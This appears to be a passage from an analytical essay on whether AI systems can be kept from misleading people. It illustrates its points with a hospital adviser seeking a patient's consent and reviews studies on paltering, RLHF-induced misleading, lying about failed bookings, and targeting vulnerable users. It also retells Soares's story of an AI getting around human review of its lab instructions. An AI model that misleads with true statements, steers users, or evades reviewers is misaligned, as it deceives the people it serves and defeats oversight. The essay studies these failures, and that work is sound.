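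This advantage is limited even before we consider what people want. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* objects to a rule that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the "wizard's oath", which forbids saying anything literally false. Ordinary language is so ambiguous that it can be hard to tell whether a statement is literally false. If 5% of patients have complications, for example, it isn't clear whether "complications are rare" is true. But we can avoid this problem by looking at what a patient expects after being told this. If she thinks her chance is 1%, she has a false belief, however we define "rare".

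A system can also be wrong about the facts. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that someone who patiently explains a conspiracy theory may be just as sincere as someone who explains a surprising truth. A rule against causing false beliefs can only be as reliable as the system's knowledge. This problem should shrink as systems learn more of the facts. But learning more about the patient won't necessarily reveal what she wants if she hasn't made up her mind.

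One commenter tried to define manipulation by your interests instead of your wants. On this definition, persuading you is counsel if it is good for you, and manipulation if it is bad for you and good for the persuader. The definition no longer depends on what you want, but someone has to decide what is good for you. It also misclassifies a well-meant guilt trip. If New York really was too dangerous for Janice, her father's weekend of emotional pressure would count as counsel.

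Byrnes had written that even plain facts can change what a person wants, which would make it very hard to inform people without changing them. Max Harms, another commenter, replied that most facts change our plans but not our deeper values. When he learned on a recent drive home that an accident had closed the road through a town, he took a detour, but he still wanted to get home. By contrast, intense stories about the suffering of pigs might change how much he cared about pigs, and he didn't want an AI to do that to him. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his case.

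This helps with much of what an adviser says. Telling a patient the survival rate is like telling a driver about a closed road, because she already cares about surviving. The adviser can safely correct her beliefs about how to get what she wants, but should be more careful about anything that would change how much she cares about things. But the pig stories might also be true, and Harms said he worries about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts.

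### Steering someone with true beliefs

If an adviser leaves out the facts against an operation, making it tell the patient everything doesn't always solve the problem, because the order in which she hears the facts can also affect her decision. One commenter on Byrnes's essay considered a series of experiences that each change a person's values half as much as the one before. We can apply the same pattern to the patient.

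Suppose she already knows all the statistics and is undecided. Her leaning runs from −1 (certain to refuse) to +1 (certain to accept) and starts at 0. The adviser has accounts by six former patients, all true and representative. Three of the patients are glad they had the operation and three regret it. The first account she reads shifts her leaning by 1/2, the next by 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, upwards if the writer is glad and downwards if not.

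| Order in which she reads the accounts | Where she ends up |
|---|---|
| Three glad, then three regretful | +0.77 |
| Alternating, starting with a glad one | +0.33 |
| Alternating, starting with a regretful one | −0.33 |
| Three regretful, then three glad | −0.77 |

She reads the same six accounts each time and can end up with the same accurate beliefs about the operation, but their order changes how much she cares about each thing the writers describe. By choosing the order, the adviser can get either decision without saying anything false or leaving anything out. Real people may be much less sensitive to order, but an adviser with a detailed listener model could look for the patients who are most sensitive to it.

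If the patient assumes that the adviser shuffled the accounts, she has a false belief about how it chose their order, and the adviser has exploited her mistake. A rule against deception could require the adviser to tell her how it chose the order. She would then have no false belief, but the first account might still move her the most. It is also unclear what she really wants, since a different order would have left her with different priorities and she has no settled ones to go back to.

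So deception is the safer of the two concepts to build a rule on, but the rule would allow some of the influence that people most want to prevent. As a system gets better at predicting how true information changes people's priorities, it has less need to deceive them to influence them.

### When training misses the deception

A concept with a clear meaning can also fail to restrain a system. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (2023) argued that this could happen with an AI trained to avoid deceptive thoughts, and he illustrated the argument with a story he called fanciful.

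An AI is designing a new kind of bacterium, and sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory that people run. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought of deceiving them as soon as the thought starts. Before sending an unusually long set of instructions, the AI notices that long instructions have led to long delays, and calculates that this set has more than a 1% chance of tying up the laboratory for 200 years. The delays happen because people are reviewing the instructions. The AI can't work this out, because thinking about how to avoid review is a step towards deception, and its training blocks such thoughts.

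But a part of the AI that monitors its thinking still notices that work on the delays keeps stopping, and tries a method that has solved other problems. It translates the problem into an abstract network of points and connections. Some of the points represent the people at the laboratory, and the numbers on the connections represent how carefully each of them checks the AI's work. The AI searches this network and finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular day of the week and send about a dozen small requests before the long one.

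The AI has found a way around human review without having a thought it was trained to recognise as deceptive. The developers never trained it to detect deception in abstract networks, and that training might damage its ability to play strategy games or route data. Soares thinks the details don't matter, because if misleading people would in fact help an AI reach its goals, an AI that is good at finding useful facts will tend to find this one too. An AI might even write another AI to do the work and fail to copy its own restrictions into it, again without having a deceptive thought.

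Soares saw two ways to prevent this. Developers could build an AI for which deceiving people really wouldn't be useful, or they could make sure it never combined its ways of thinking into a deceptive plan. He thought the second would require a much deeper understanding of how the AI thinks than most people expect. He also warned that training might seem to work on simpler systems, because they haven't yet learned the abstract methods that would get around it.

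Mark Xu, a researcher who read a draft, objected that people who hope to train honest AI mostly want it to report its own thinking faithfully, and don't just plan to punish deceptive behaviour. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who did think that punishing deception might be enough. He expected training an AI to report its thinking to run into a similar problem, because the AI might understand its thinking but not care about reporting it. Xu also asked why the AI would get around its training in such an exotic way instead of a more ordinary one, and Soares agreed that this was a fair question.

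In a more ordinary case, developers might train an adviser to reject any plan that involves giving a patient a false belief. The adviser writes a dozen true answers to a patient's question about her surgeon and passes them to a program that picks the one most likely to get her consent. The program picks "She has been a surgeon for twenty years." It scores each answer without representing what the patient will believe, so there is no planned false belief for the adviser to reject. The reply selector that Hackenburg and colleagues built works similarly.

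This is a failure of enforcement. Anyone who knew how often the surgeon had done the operation, and asked the patient what she now believed, could see that the answer had misled her. Developers might fix this problem by checking what patients believe after a conversation instead of checking the adviser's thoughts. Byrnes worries about a failure of meaning, where nobody could say what the rule requires even if they knew everything about the patient and the adviser. Better checks wouldn't fix that, because the checkers wouldn't know what to look for.

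The moon example fits a failure of enforcement better than Byrnes's conclusion suggests. The engineer's intuitive idea of the moon doesn't affect the route because the engineer plans with a different model. Soares's AI likewise gets around its training by planning in a form the training never covered. In both cases, the remedy is to restate the concept in the terms the planner uses. An engineer can do this for the moon by calculating its true distance. Developers could try to do it for deception by having the system compare what it predicts a person will believe with its own information about what is true.

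It is much less clear how they would do it for the patient who read six true accounts in an order chosen to make her accept. Two people could know exactly why the adviser chose that order, and what the patient would have decided if she had read the accounts in any other order, and still disagree about whether the adviser manipulated her.

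## Do systems trained not to lie mislead in other ways?

Soares's story suggests that an AI system could learn to avoid whatever its developers train against and still mislead people in other ways. Researchers saw something like this in at least one experiment, when they filtered lies out of a model's training and it learned instead to talk its users out of what they wanted. The experiment used a small model and simulated users, so it shows only that this can happen. But a test that counted only lies would have scored the change as an improvement.

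### What honesty tests count

A model that gives a false answer may be dishonest or just ignorant. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tell these apart by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it believes. They ask it a factual question several times in a neutral way, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They also put it in a situation where a false answer would be useful. They count its answer in that situation as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, even if the belief is wrong.

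The benchmark has about 1,500 of these situations. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types, including one where the model is privately given facts and encouraged to tell the user something false. A hospital's adviser could easily be in that position. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, the newest from early 2025. Of the ten whose rates they list, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of situations, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 27%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest.

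Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded omissions from their measure of lying. If a patient asks how often her surgeon has done an operation and the adviser says "twenty years", the adviser hasn't contradicted its own belief. They would probably record this answer as an evasion. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of situations, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded, refused or shown no settled belief in at least 27%. An evasion could be a frank "I can't discuss that" or an answer designed to mislead. A model could therefore improve its lying score by learning to mislead with true statements.

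Developers' own reports have had similar limits. Ren and colleagues say that Anthropic described its 2023 honesty tests as checking whether models gave accurate and factual information, which measures knowledge more than honesty. They also mention the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, which describes GPT-4 pretending to be visually impaired so that a worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Outright lies like this are much easier to recognise than true answers that mislead.

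Some newer definitions do cover misleading by omission. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) counts concealing facts as deception if the model does it deliberately to create or maintain a belief it considers false. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instructs its judges to treat withholding information as deceptive only if there is evidence that the model was trying to give or preserve a materially false impression. The consent-seeking adviser's conduct meets both definitions. But a judge who reads "She has been a surgeon for twenty years" may not know how few of these operations she has done, or that the adviser chose the sentence because this patient would misread it.

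### Training on approval

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate the model's replies, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Raters can only reward what they notice, so a wrong reply that seems right may be rated as highly as a correct one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that RLHF made models' wrong answers more convincing. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one source of reward and from 47% to 70% with another. Their approval of incorrect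 programs rose from 30% to 48%.

The reading model backed its wrong answers with invented evidence and with genuine fragments picked from the passage. Wen and colleagues counted either as misleading if the evaluator approved the wrong answer. This measure doesn't require knowing whether the model believed its answer, but it would miss a correct answer that gave someone a false impression about something else.

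Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that at least 86% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model, which stood in for human raters during training, did not receive the passages. When they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

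They blamed the missing text for the original result, but their own experiments suggest it wasn't the whole cause. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model no longer earned more reward while becoming less accurate. They also repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests on people. So the size of the effect Wen and colleagues reported is in doubt, but we can't conclude that there was no effect.

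The dispute does suggest that a model's incentive to mislead is strongest when it can't find the right answer or the rater can't recognise it. Otherwise, the truth is a good way to win approval. Wen's team defended the reward model's limited information as realistic for human evaluation, and a patient rating her adviser is similarly limited. She hasn't seen the surgeon's records, so she may be just as pleased with "twenty years" as with a full answer.

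### More paltering, but more lying too

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models trained for immediate user satisfaction. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. In one set of tests, a model helped people shop for products such as phones and televisions. The buyer wanted a particular feature but could see only the price, while the model might know whether the product had it. The table shows how often one model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature.

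| What the model could see | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused about the products, Liang and colleagues compared its claims with its credences. They estimated these from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers when they asked it directly. If $p$ is its credence that a statement is true, and $y$ is 1 when it claims the statement is true and 0 when it claims it is false, their index of indifference to truth is

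$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model is 90% confident that each of five phones has a feature and 10% confident about each of five others. If it says yes to the first five and no to the rest, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it says yes to nine of the ten, including all those it is confident about, the correlation drops to 1/3 and the index rises to 0.67.

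Training raised the index by about 0.29. The model still had much of the relevant information but had stopped basing its claims on it. But the index misses some kinds of dishonesty. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would have a correlation of −1 and an index of 0, so Liang and colleagues also check the sign. If a buyer asks whether a phone supports 5G and the model praises the phone's speed, it may have made no explicit claim to compare with its credence.

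For that reason they also had another language model label each reply for paltering and three other faults: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words" and unverified claims. In the shopping test, paltering rose by 57.8%, more than any other fault, and unverified claims rose by 55.6%. The increases were much smaller elsewhere, with paltering up by about 8% across a broader set of tasks and by about 4% on political questions.

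After training, paltering was also the fault most strongly associated with bad purchases. The associated drop in the buyer's outcome grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the drop for unverified claims stayed at just over 0.5. But the analysis controlled only for the other three faults, not for outright false claims. A reply could palter about one feature and lie about another, so some of the harm attributed to paltering may have come from lies.

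Both lies and palters increased, so these results don't show palters replacing lies. The model had learned to please buyers, and true and false statements could both do that. Because its training didn't penalise lying, the model had no need to choose between them.

Measuring paltering also depends on how people read a text. Individual raters agreed very little about which replies contained these faults, although the language model matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time. Selective emphasis aimed at one listener would be even harder to label. "This phone is excellent for photographs" is a helpful answer for a photographer but may mislead a buyer who, as the model correctly predicts, will take praise for the camera as praise for the whole phone.

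Liang and colleagues also told several models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, as a hospital's adviser might have to. All four faults became more common, and paltering rose by 9.7% in GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that instructions can bring out these faults without further training, though it doesn't show that a hospital's adviser would mislead patients without being told to favour the hospital.

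### Filtering out the lies

Williams, Carroll and colleagues came closer to testing what happens when developers try to stop a model from lying. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad feedback if the model admitted it. The model soon learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

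The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model no longer learned to lie about the booking, but it did learn to discourage the user from making it, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who gave up on the trip would never find out that the booking had failed.

The weather might really be bad, and a question isn't a statement, so a test like MASK would find no lie here. Under the definition in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, the model might still have deceived the user if it deliberately concealed the failure. Williams and colleagues labelled the behaviour as nudging the user not to book, so they could detect it without settling whether it was deception. But they had to know that users might be steered away from booking before they could look for it.

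A related task shows selective emphasis more directly. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better feedback if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences. The researchers admit that this reward was unrealistic, but the model's behavior resembles that of an adviser who is rewarded when people consent and so stops mentioning three months off work.

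Filtering also had trouble with borderline cases. In two other tasks, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from those that remained. This supports the worry that a system searching for whatever works will rely heavily on cases a rule doesn't clearly forbid.

*AI Deception* treats this as a general pattern, in which attempts to suppress deception select for forms that are harder to detect. One booking task is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the outcome may depend on what developers penalise. Abdulhai and colleagues reduced deception by training a model on its listener's beliefs instead of looking for lies, which should discourage paltering too. But they judged the result by the same score they used in training, so they may have missed new ways of misleading that the score didn't cover.

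### Different answers for different users

Williams and colleagues also tested whether a model would treat susceptible users differently. In a task resembling therapy, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most gave good feedback for sound advice, but a small group gave good feedback when the model encouraged them to give in. Even when this group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the susceptible users from background information about each user.

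This is a simple form of listener modelling. The model had learned which descriptions of people went with which reactions, and it chose its replies accordingly. The descriptions often implied that a user was gullible, which made this easy, but the result also held when they didn't. Most conversations were harmless, so standard tests for flattery and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

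The model's written reasoning wouldn't have reliably exposed the manipulation either. In a version of the experiment where 10% of users were susceptible, the researchers let the model reason privately before replying. It almost always justified encouraging these users by appealing to their well-being, although it was often openly willing to manipulate them for their own supposed good. A judge who needs evidence of an attempt to mislead could find only misplaced kindness in some of these explanations. Written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what produced a reply.

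### Advisers with hidden incentives

Unlike these training experiments, the study by Shen and colleagues used real people. For example, someone might ask GPT-4o whether mental health apps help when it had a hidden commercial incentive to promote paid ones. They define manipulation as the hidden pursuit of an aim that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. By this definition, GPT-4o could manipulate someone with an accurate list of the advantages of paid apps.

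A rating of each conversation's truthfulness was among the detection tools that failed to predict how far people's beliefs moved. Its correlation with the size of the change was 0.004. This suggests that an adviser can move people's beliefs just as far without seeming untruthful. It doesn't show that truthful advisers misled people just as much, because the study also included well-meant advice, and a large change in belief can be towards the truth.

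In a later experiment, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. As they talked, some of them saw disclosures in the chat window about the model's tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than the beliefs of people who saw no disclosures.

This is more encouraging than the case of Zaire, who knew why she was seeing advertisements for baby products and still felt drawn to them. But the disclosures revealed both the aim and the tactics, so we can't tell which helped. And because every participant had a harmful adviser, we don't know whether the warnings would also make people reject good advice.

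Such an interface would probably work less well on "She has been a surgeon for twenty years", because it checks for tactics like flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority, and this sentence is an ordinary answer. Telling the patient that the adviser is rewarded if she consents might still prompt her to ask how many of these operations the surgeon has done.

### How large is the gap, and what causes it?

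Tests of lying clearly don't measure everything that misleads people. A model can pass MASK while paltering, and in the booking task a filter stopped the lies but not the steering. We know much less about how often this happens in the systems people use. The booking result comes from one small model, and Liang and colleagues found increases in paltering ranging from about 4% to 58%, depending on the task. Those increases followed training for user satisfaction, so we can't infer from them how much a model would palter after training that stopped it from lying.

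Models don't seem to need to model their listeners to mislead in these ways. Wen and colleagues used rewards that stood in for human raters in general, and Liang and colleagues found more paltering without giving the model a profile of each buyer. A model can learn that vague praise pleases people without knowing anything about the person it is talking to. However, Liang and colleagues also found that paltering increased when models reasoned before replying, by 11.5% in GPT-4o-mini. The models may have been considering how users would react, but the experiment didn't test this.

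The targeting experiment by Williams and colleagues is the best evidence that knowledge of individuals can make a model's behavior worse, but in that experiment the model openly encouraged susceptible users to do harmful things. The change from lying to steering happened in the booking task, where the model had the same reason to hide the failure from every user. So neither result shows a model choosing a true sentence because it would mislead one particular person.

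A better experiment would reward two advisers when patients consent to an operation and penalise both for every false statement. Only one adviser would receive a detailed record of each patient. If that adviser's patients came away with more false beliefs about the operation, its model of the patients would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to ask the patients what they believed, because the transcripts might contain only true statements from both advisers.

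## What rule could such a system be given?

Penalising false statements would still let an adviser mislead patients with true ones, so developers would need a broader rule. Some proposals compare the listener with how she would have been without the AI, or restrict the AI's aims. Others make the AI reveal its methods, let the listener set the limits, or stop it from learning much about her.

### Leaving the listener's values where they were

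Max Harms, who worried about an AI changing his values with a series of facts, had proposed a formula to prevent this in his 2024 essay "Formal Faux Corrigibility". As *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* explains, he didn't know how to define the difference between counsel and manipulation, so as a stopgap he penalised both. His formula scores each policy $\pi$ that an AI might follow:

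$$\text{score}(\pi)=\text{empowerment}(\pi)\times \text{sim}\big(P(V\mid \pi),\,P(V\mid \pi_0)\big)$$

Empowerment is how much the policy adds to a person's power, meaning the extent to which her actions bring about what she values. A queen whose servants read her face and serve her favourite dish whatever she orders has no power in this sense, because her orders change nothing. The other factor compares the values $V$ she is likely to have under the AI's policy with those she would be likely to have under $\pi_0$, the policy of doing nothing. It is 1 if the AI makes no difference to her values and gets closer to 0 as the difference grows. Without this factor, an AI could score well by giving someone more power while changing what she wanted to do with it.

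Suppose that, without an adviser, a patient has a 60% chance of ending up caring most about relief from pain and a 40% chance of caring most about avoiding risk. An adviser that tells her moving stories about people whose pain ended changes these chances to 90% and 10%. The two distributions overlap by 60 + 10 = 70%, so a simple measure of similarity gives 0.7, and the adviser loses 30% of its score. This penalty discourages the stories but doesn't forbid them, because the adviser would still do better by telling them if a policy that included them raised her empowerment by more than 43%.

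The formula penalizes changes that a person would welcome, such as those that come from talking about the history of philosophy, just as heavily as unwelcome ones. Harms pointed this out himself and has since warned that the formula has critical flaws. When Byrnes objected that plain facts also change what people want, Harms answered that the rule should protect only deeper values, not plans. Byrnes said the goal was still too abstract for him to know how to give it to the kind of AI he studies.

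A rule that protects only deeper values permits most of what the consent-seeking adviser does. The patient will probably care equally about surviving whether she hears "90% survive" or "10% die", so the adviser can use whichever wording gets consent more often. The rule also allows the adviser to say "She has been a surgeon for twenty years", because this changes only a belief. Reminders that her daughter will worry would break the rule if they made the patient care more about her daughter's feelings, but not if they only wore her down.

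Doing nothing is also a strange baseline when other people are trying to influence the patient. If a seller of fake cures would have changed her values had the adviser done nothing, the adviser would score best by letting that happen, or even by making the same change itself. Harms acknowledges this problem and suggests comparing her values with what they would be if the AI paused for only a moment. The adviser could then defend her against the seller, but it could also change her values gradually. If each message raised her chance of caring most about pain relief by one percentage point, each would score 0.99 for similarity, and 30 messages would raise that chance from 60% to 90%.

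The baseline could instead be what the patient would conclude after ideal reflection, with unlimited time and good conditions. An AI would then be manipulating her if it pushed her away from those conclusions and counselling her if it pushed her towards them. Tarsney's definitions of deception and manipulation are similar but assume sufficient rather than unlimited time. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, but he asks whether reflection has a definite result, since a person given infinite time might go mad.

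A more practical problem is that this rule ignores how the patient reaches her conclusion. In the earlier example with four facts, her chance of consenting was 50% after she heard all four, but would have been 30% if she had given each the weight she would endorse. If the adviser tells her only that physiotherapy works about as well for many patients, her chance falls from an initial 50% to 30%. The adviser would therefore follow the rule perfectly by hiding the other three facts from her. It could also tell her everything and warn her that she might be giving too much weight to her granddaughter, but the rule gives it no reason to prefer that.

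### Not aiming at the listener's decision

Another kind of rule would let the patient reach any decision but forbid the adviser to aim at a particular one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) showed how to train a system this way in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if what we want from it is hard to specify and deliberately acting on it can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The system has no incentive to change those beliefs in any direction, so nobody has to decide which beliefs are right.

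Their method rewards a system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part of the world. To score an action $a$, the designers work out what would happen if the system took that action but the delicate part, $Z$, developed as it would have after some default action $\bar a$:

$$\text{score}(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

Here $U$ is the reward the system would ordinarily receive. Suppose the patient's state of mind is the delicate part, the default is to give her both figures, and the adviser ordinarily earns one point for each patient who consents.

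| Wording | Ordinary score per 100 patients | Score with their state of mind held at the default |
|---|---|---|
| "90% survive" | 82 | 70 |
| "10% die" | 56 | 70 |
| Both figures | 70 | 70 |

With the new score, the adviser has no reason to prefer any of the wordings. It also has no reason to say "twenty years" to get her consent, or to mention her daughter.

The wordings still affect her. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained this way may systematically change the delicate part as a side effect, so they consider the method safe only if that part is also "stable", meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and hear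 from many sides.

The patient's reaction to wording isn't stable in this way. If the hospital also rewarded short answers, the adviser would stop giving both figures. The patient's chance of accepting would then rise by 12 points or fall by 14, depending on which figure the adviser kept, even though it gained nothing from either change.

The method is also hard to apply to a conversation. Beyond a single step, experiments can't show how much of an effect passed through the delicate part. To train an adviser not to exploit a model of the patient, the designers would therefore need a good model of what the patient would have thought at each point if the adviser had said the default thing instead.

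### Can a teacher not care about the answer?

Byrnes considered a rule like this and rejected it. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover important truths and explain them to people, and he doubts that an AI could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether they understood. He wants an AI like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where we are confused and keeps looking for a better explanation. Such an AI is optimising what we believe, and our beliefs affect what we want. In Sahbane and colleagues' betting game, a player trained without any influence over its partner never learned to tell the partner anything useful, which is a simple version of the same problem.

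One commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without aiming for them to reach any particular conclusion. If they understood a powerful argument and still dismissed it because of some bias, the AI wouldn't try to get around the bias.

This separation seems possible in the patient's case. Suppose the hospital quizzes her after the conversation on how many people die in the operation, how long recovery takes, how well physiotherapy works and how often her surgeon has done the operation. The hospital rewards the adviser only for her correct answers. The adviser then has a reason to mention that the surgeon has done the operation only twice, and to try another explanation if she seems confused, but it gains nothing from her decision. By Ward and colleagues' test, it intends her to understand but doesn't intend her to accept or refuse.

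A very small extra incentive could undo this. Suppose patients answer nine out of ten quiz questions correctly after hearing any of three explanations, but 62%, 70% and 78% of them consent, depending on the explanation. An adviser rewarded only for quiz results has no reason to prefer one. If it also earned a thousandth of a point for each consent, it would always choose the explanation that led 78% to consent. Patients would do just as well on the quiz, so the hospital couldn't detect the change from their answers. Whoever writes the quiz can steer patients too, for instance by leaving out the question about physiotherapy.

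Understanding is harder to separate from the conclusion when the conclusion is a fact. Whether an operation is worth the risk depends partly on what the patient values, so an adviser can reasonably stop once she understands her options. But whether she has cancer doesn't depend on her values, so if she understands the test results and still refuses to believe them, an adviser that doesn't care what she concludes has stopped teaching too soon. Byrnes was mostly thinking of cases like this, such as an AI trying to explain an unexpected danger in a plan for building more advanced AI.

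The teacher objection therefore seems to defeat a rule against aiming at beliefs, but not a rule against aiming at choices. An adviser can try to convince the patient that she has cancer and foresee that she will then choose treatment, without trying to get her to choose it. The second rule works only if the effects the system intends are distinct from those it merely foresees, and they won't be if its goals don't separate what the patient believes from what she does.

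Another commenter on Byrnes's essay would let an AI try to change people's beliefs only in limited ways that depend on the situation. If people ask it to help write rules for future AI systems, it should explain the considerations they asked about without planning for what they will do as a result. If it thinks they are about to make a mistake, it may say so openly, but it shouldn't frame the discussion to lead them to a different answer. Under this rule, the adviser could tell the patient "I think you should have this operation, and here is why". It couldn't say "90% survive" because that would lead her to the same decision without her knowing its opinion.

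### Judging an influence by people it didn't change

Another proposal counts the user's possible later opinions, including those they would hold without the influence. A commenter on Byrnes's essay described it, with low confidence in the details, as the idea behind an appendix on subtle manipulation in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. The AI considers every action it could take and the person its user might become after each one. It takes an action only if all these possible future selves, taken together, approve of it. An advertisement that made anyone who saw it want a world full of paperclips would fail this test, because most of the future selves wouldn't have seen it and would hate the result.

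This rule works well for the patient who reads six true accounts by former patients in an order the adviser chooses. The first account determines which way she leans, and half of the possible orders begin with someone who is glad about the operation. A patient who read a glad account first might approve of the order afterwards, but one who read a regretful account first probably wouldn't. The adviser can't justify an order by pointing to the opinions it created.

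The verdict is less clear if there is only one powerful account and it favours the operation. The result then depends on how much weight the rule gives to the future selves who never read it. The commenter suggested that, with equal weights, the person's values should probably move about half as far as the account would take them. But someone could change the result by arguing that reading the account is the normal outcome, or that not reading it is. The commenter guessed that the proposal would give terrible results for extremely capable systems if it relied only on future humans, though it might work if those humans could hand over to a trustworthy AI before systems became that capable. A participant in the same discussion recalled that a researcher who had thought about it further now believed the sketch wasn't enough.

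### Only influence that the speaker could disclose

AI developers have adopted some of these ideas in the rules for their own systems. Anthropic's constitution, a 2026 document that describes how its Claude models should behave, forbids lying and intentionally creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, said that deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding was a way of misleading them.

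Both documents would rule out the consent-seeking adviser's answer about the surgeon, even though every word of it is true. It is less clear whether they would rule out the same answer from the script-following adviser, because both documents concern what a system does intentionally or deliberately.

The disclosure test works well on the choice of wording. The consent-seeking adviser would have to say "I told you that 90% survive because more patients accept when I put it that way", which would work against its aim. An adviser that gave both figures could explain that each figure alone tends to sway people, without undermining its own aim. A patient who heard the explanation would know the adviser's reporting policy, like the judge who understands the prosecutor's test. The adviser could still influence her, but she would no longer be wrong about what its words were evidence of.

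A system that has no objection to manipulating people might be comfortable disclosing it, so its comfort is a poor test. An adviser with a listener model could instead predict how disclosure would change the listener's response. Suppose that 82% of patients like this one accept a treatment after hearing "90% survive", but only 71% accept if the adviser also explains why it chose those words. If the adviser gives both the survival and death rates, 70% accept with or without an explanation. The drop when the adviser explains the shorter wording suggests that much of that wording's effect depends on the patient not knowing why it was chosen.

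This version of the test would sometimes rule out harmless influence. A nurse who chats to a child to distract him from a needle would fail it, because telling him why would draw his attention back to the needle. The test would also allow some influence that people object to, since knowing about a tactic doesn't always weaken it, as Zaire's case showed.

Whether disclosure helps in practice depends a great deal on how people see it. Smith and colleagues, whose warnings reduced belief change by 78%, first tested their interface, DISARM, on 12 people. After the chatbot's third reply, the prototype showed a compulsory notice that the chatbot might be manipulative. It then labelled suspicious replies as using emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users could open a label to see the exact words, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. A side panel listed everything detected so far.

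People used the labels and mostly ignored the panel, which they found overwhelming. One said the labels explained "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". For the main study, the researchers kept the labels and removed the panel. They also made the chatbot's manipulation subtler, because people had less interest in the warnings when it was obvious. The response to the panel suggests that an adviser couldn't satisfy a duty to disclose by publishing a complete account of how it chose its words. The patient would need to see the most important part at the right moment, and the adviser would have to choose which part that was.

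In the main experiment, people who saw the warnings also thought the chatbot was less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned, and its advice more biased and harder to act on. That was a sensible reaction to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. But Smith and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated warnings could make people distrust AI advice in general. They also cite earlier research in which disclosure backfired, for example by making people feel pressured to follow advice they didn't trust.

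Disclosure also helps only if it is honest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* mainly addresses the concern that an AI trained to answer questions about what it knows might instead learn to say what a human would conclude. The two answers are the same whenever the people judging them can tell what happened, so those cases can't show which way of answering the AI has learned. An adviser trained this way might explain its choice of words with whatever reason a reviewer would find plausible.

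"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests an approach for use if the problem had to be handled today, which is to train several question-answering systems in different ways and treat an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A system that has gone wrong is expected to answer as a fooled human would, so one alarming report should be heeded even if the others are reassuring. This works only if nobody has trained the systems to be alarming, and according to the report it would almost certainly break down for large models that have learned to do their own optimisation.

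### The listener's own standard, set in advance

A rule could also let the patient decide what counts as manipulation, as the commenter who trusted human judgement proposed in the discussion of Byrnes's essay. She would have to decide beforehand, since someone who has been brainwashed will approve of the brainwashing.

Another participant wanted different standards for predictions and preferences. They wouldn't feel manipulated if they changed their plans because an AI honestly described what it expected each choice to lead to. But they would want the AI to ask before changing what they liked, even if the change was small and they would probably accept it, such as enjoying salad more than burgers.

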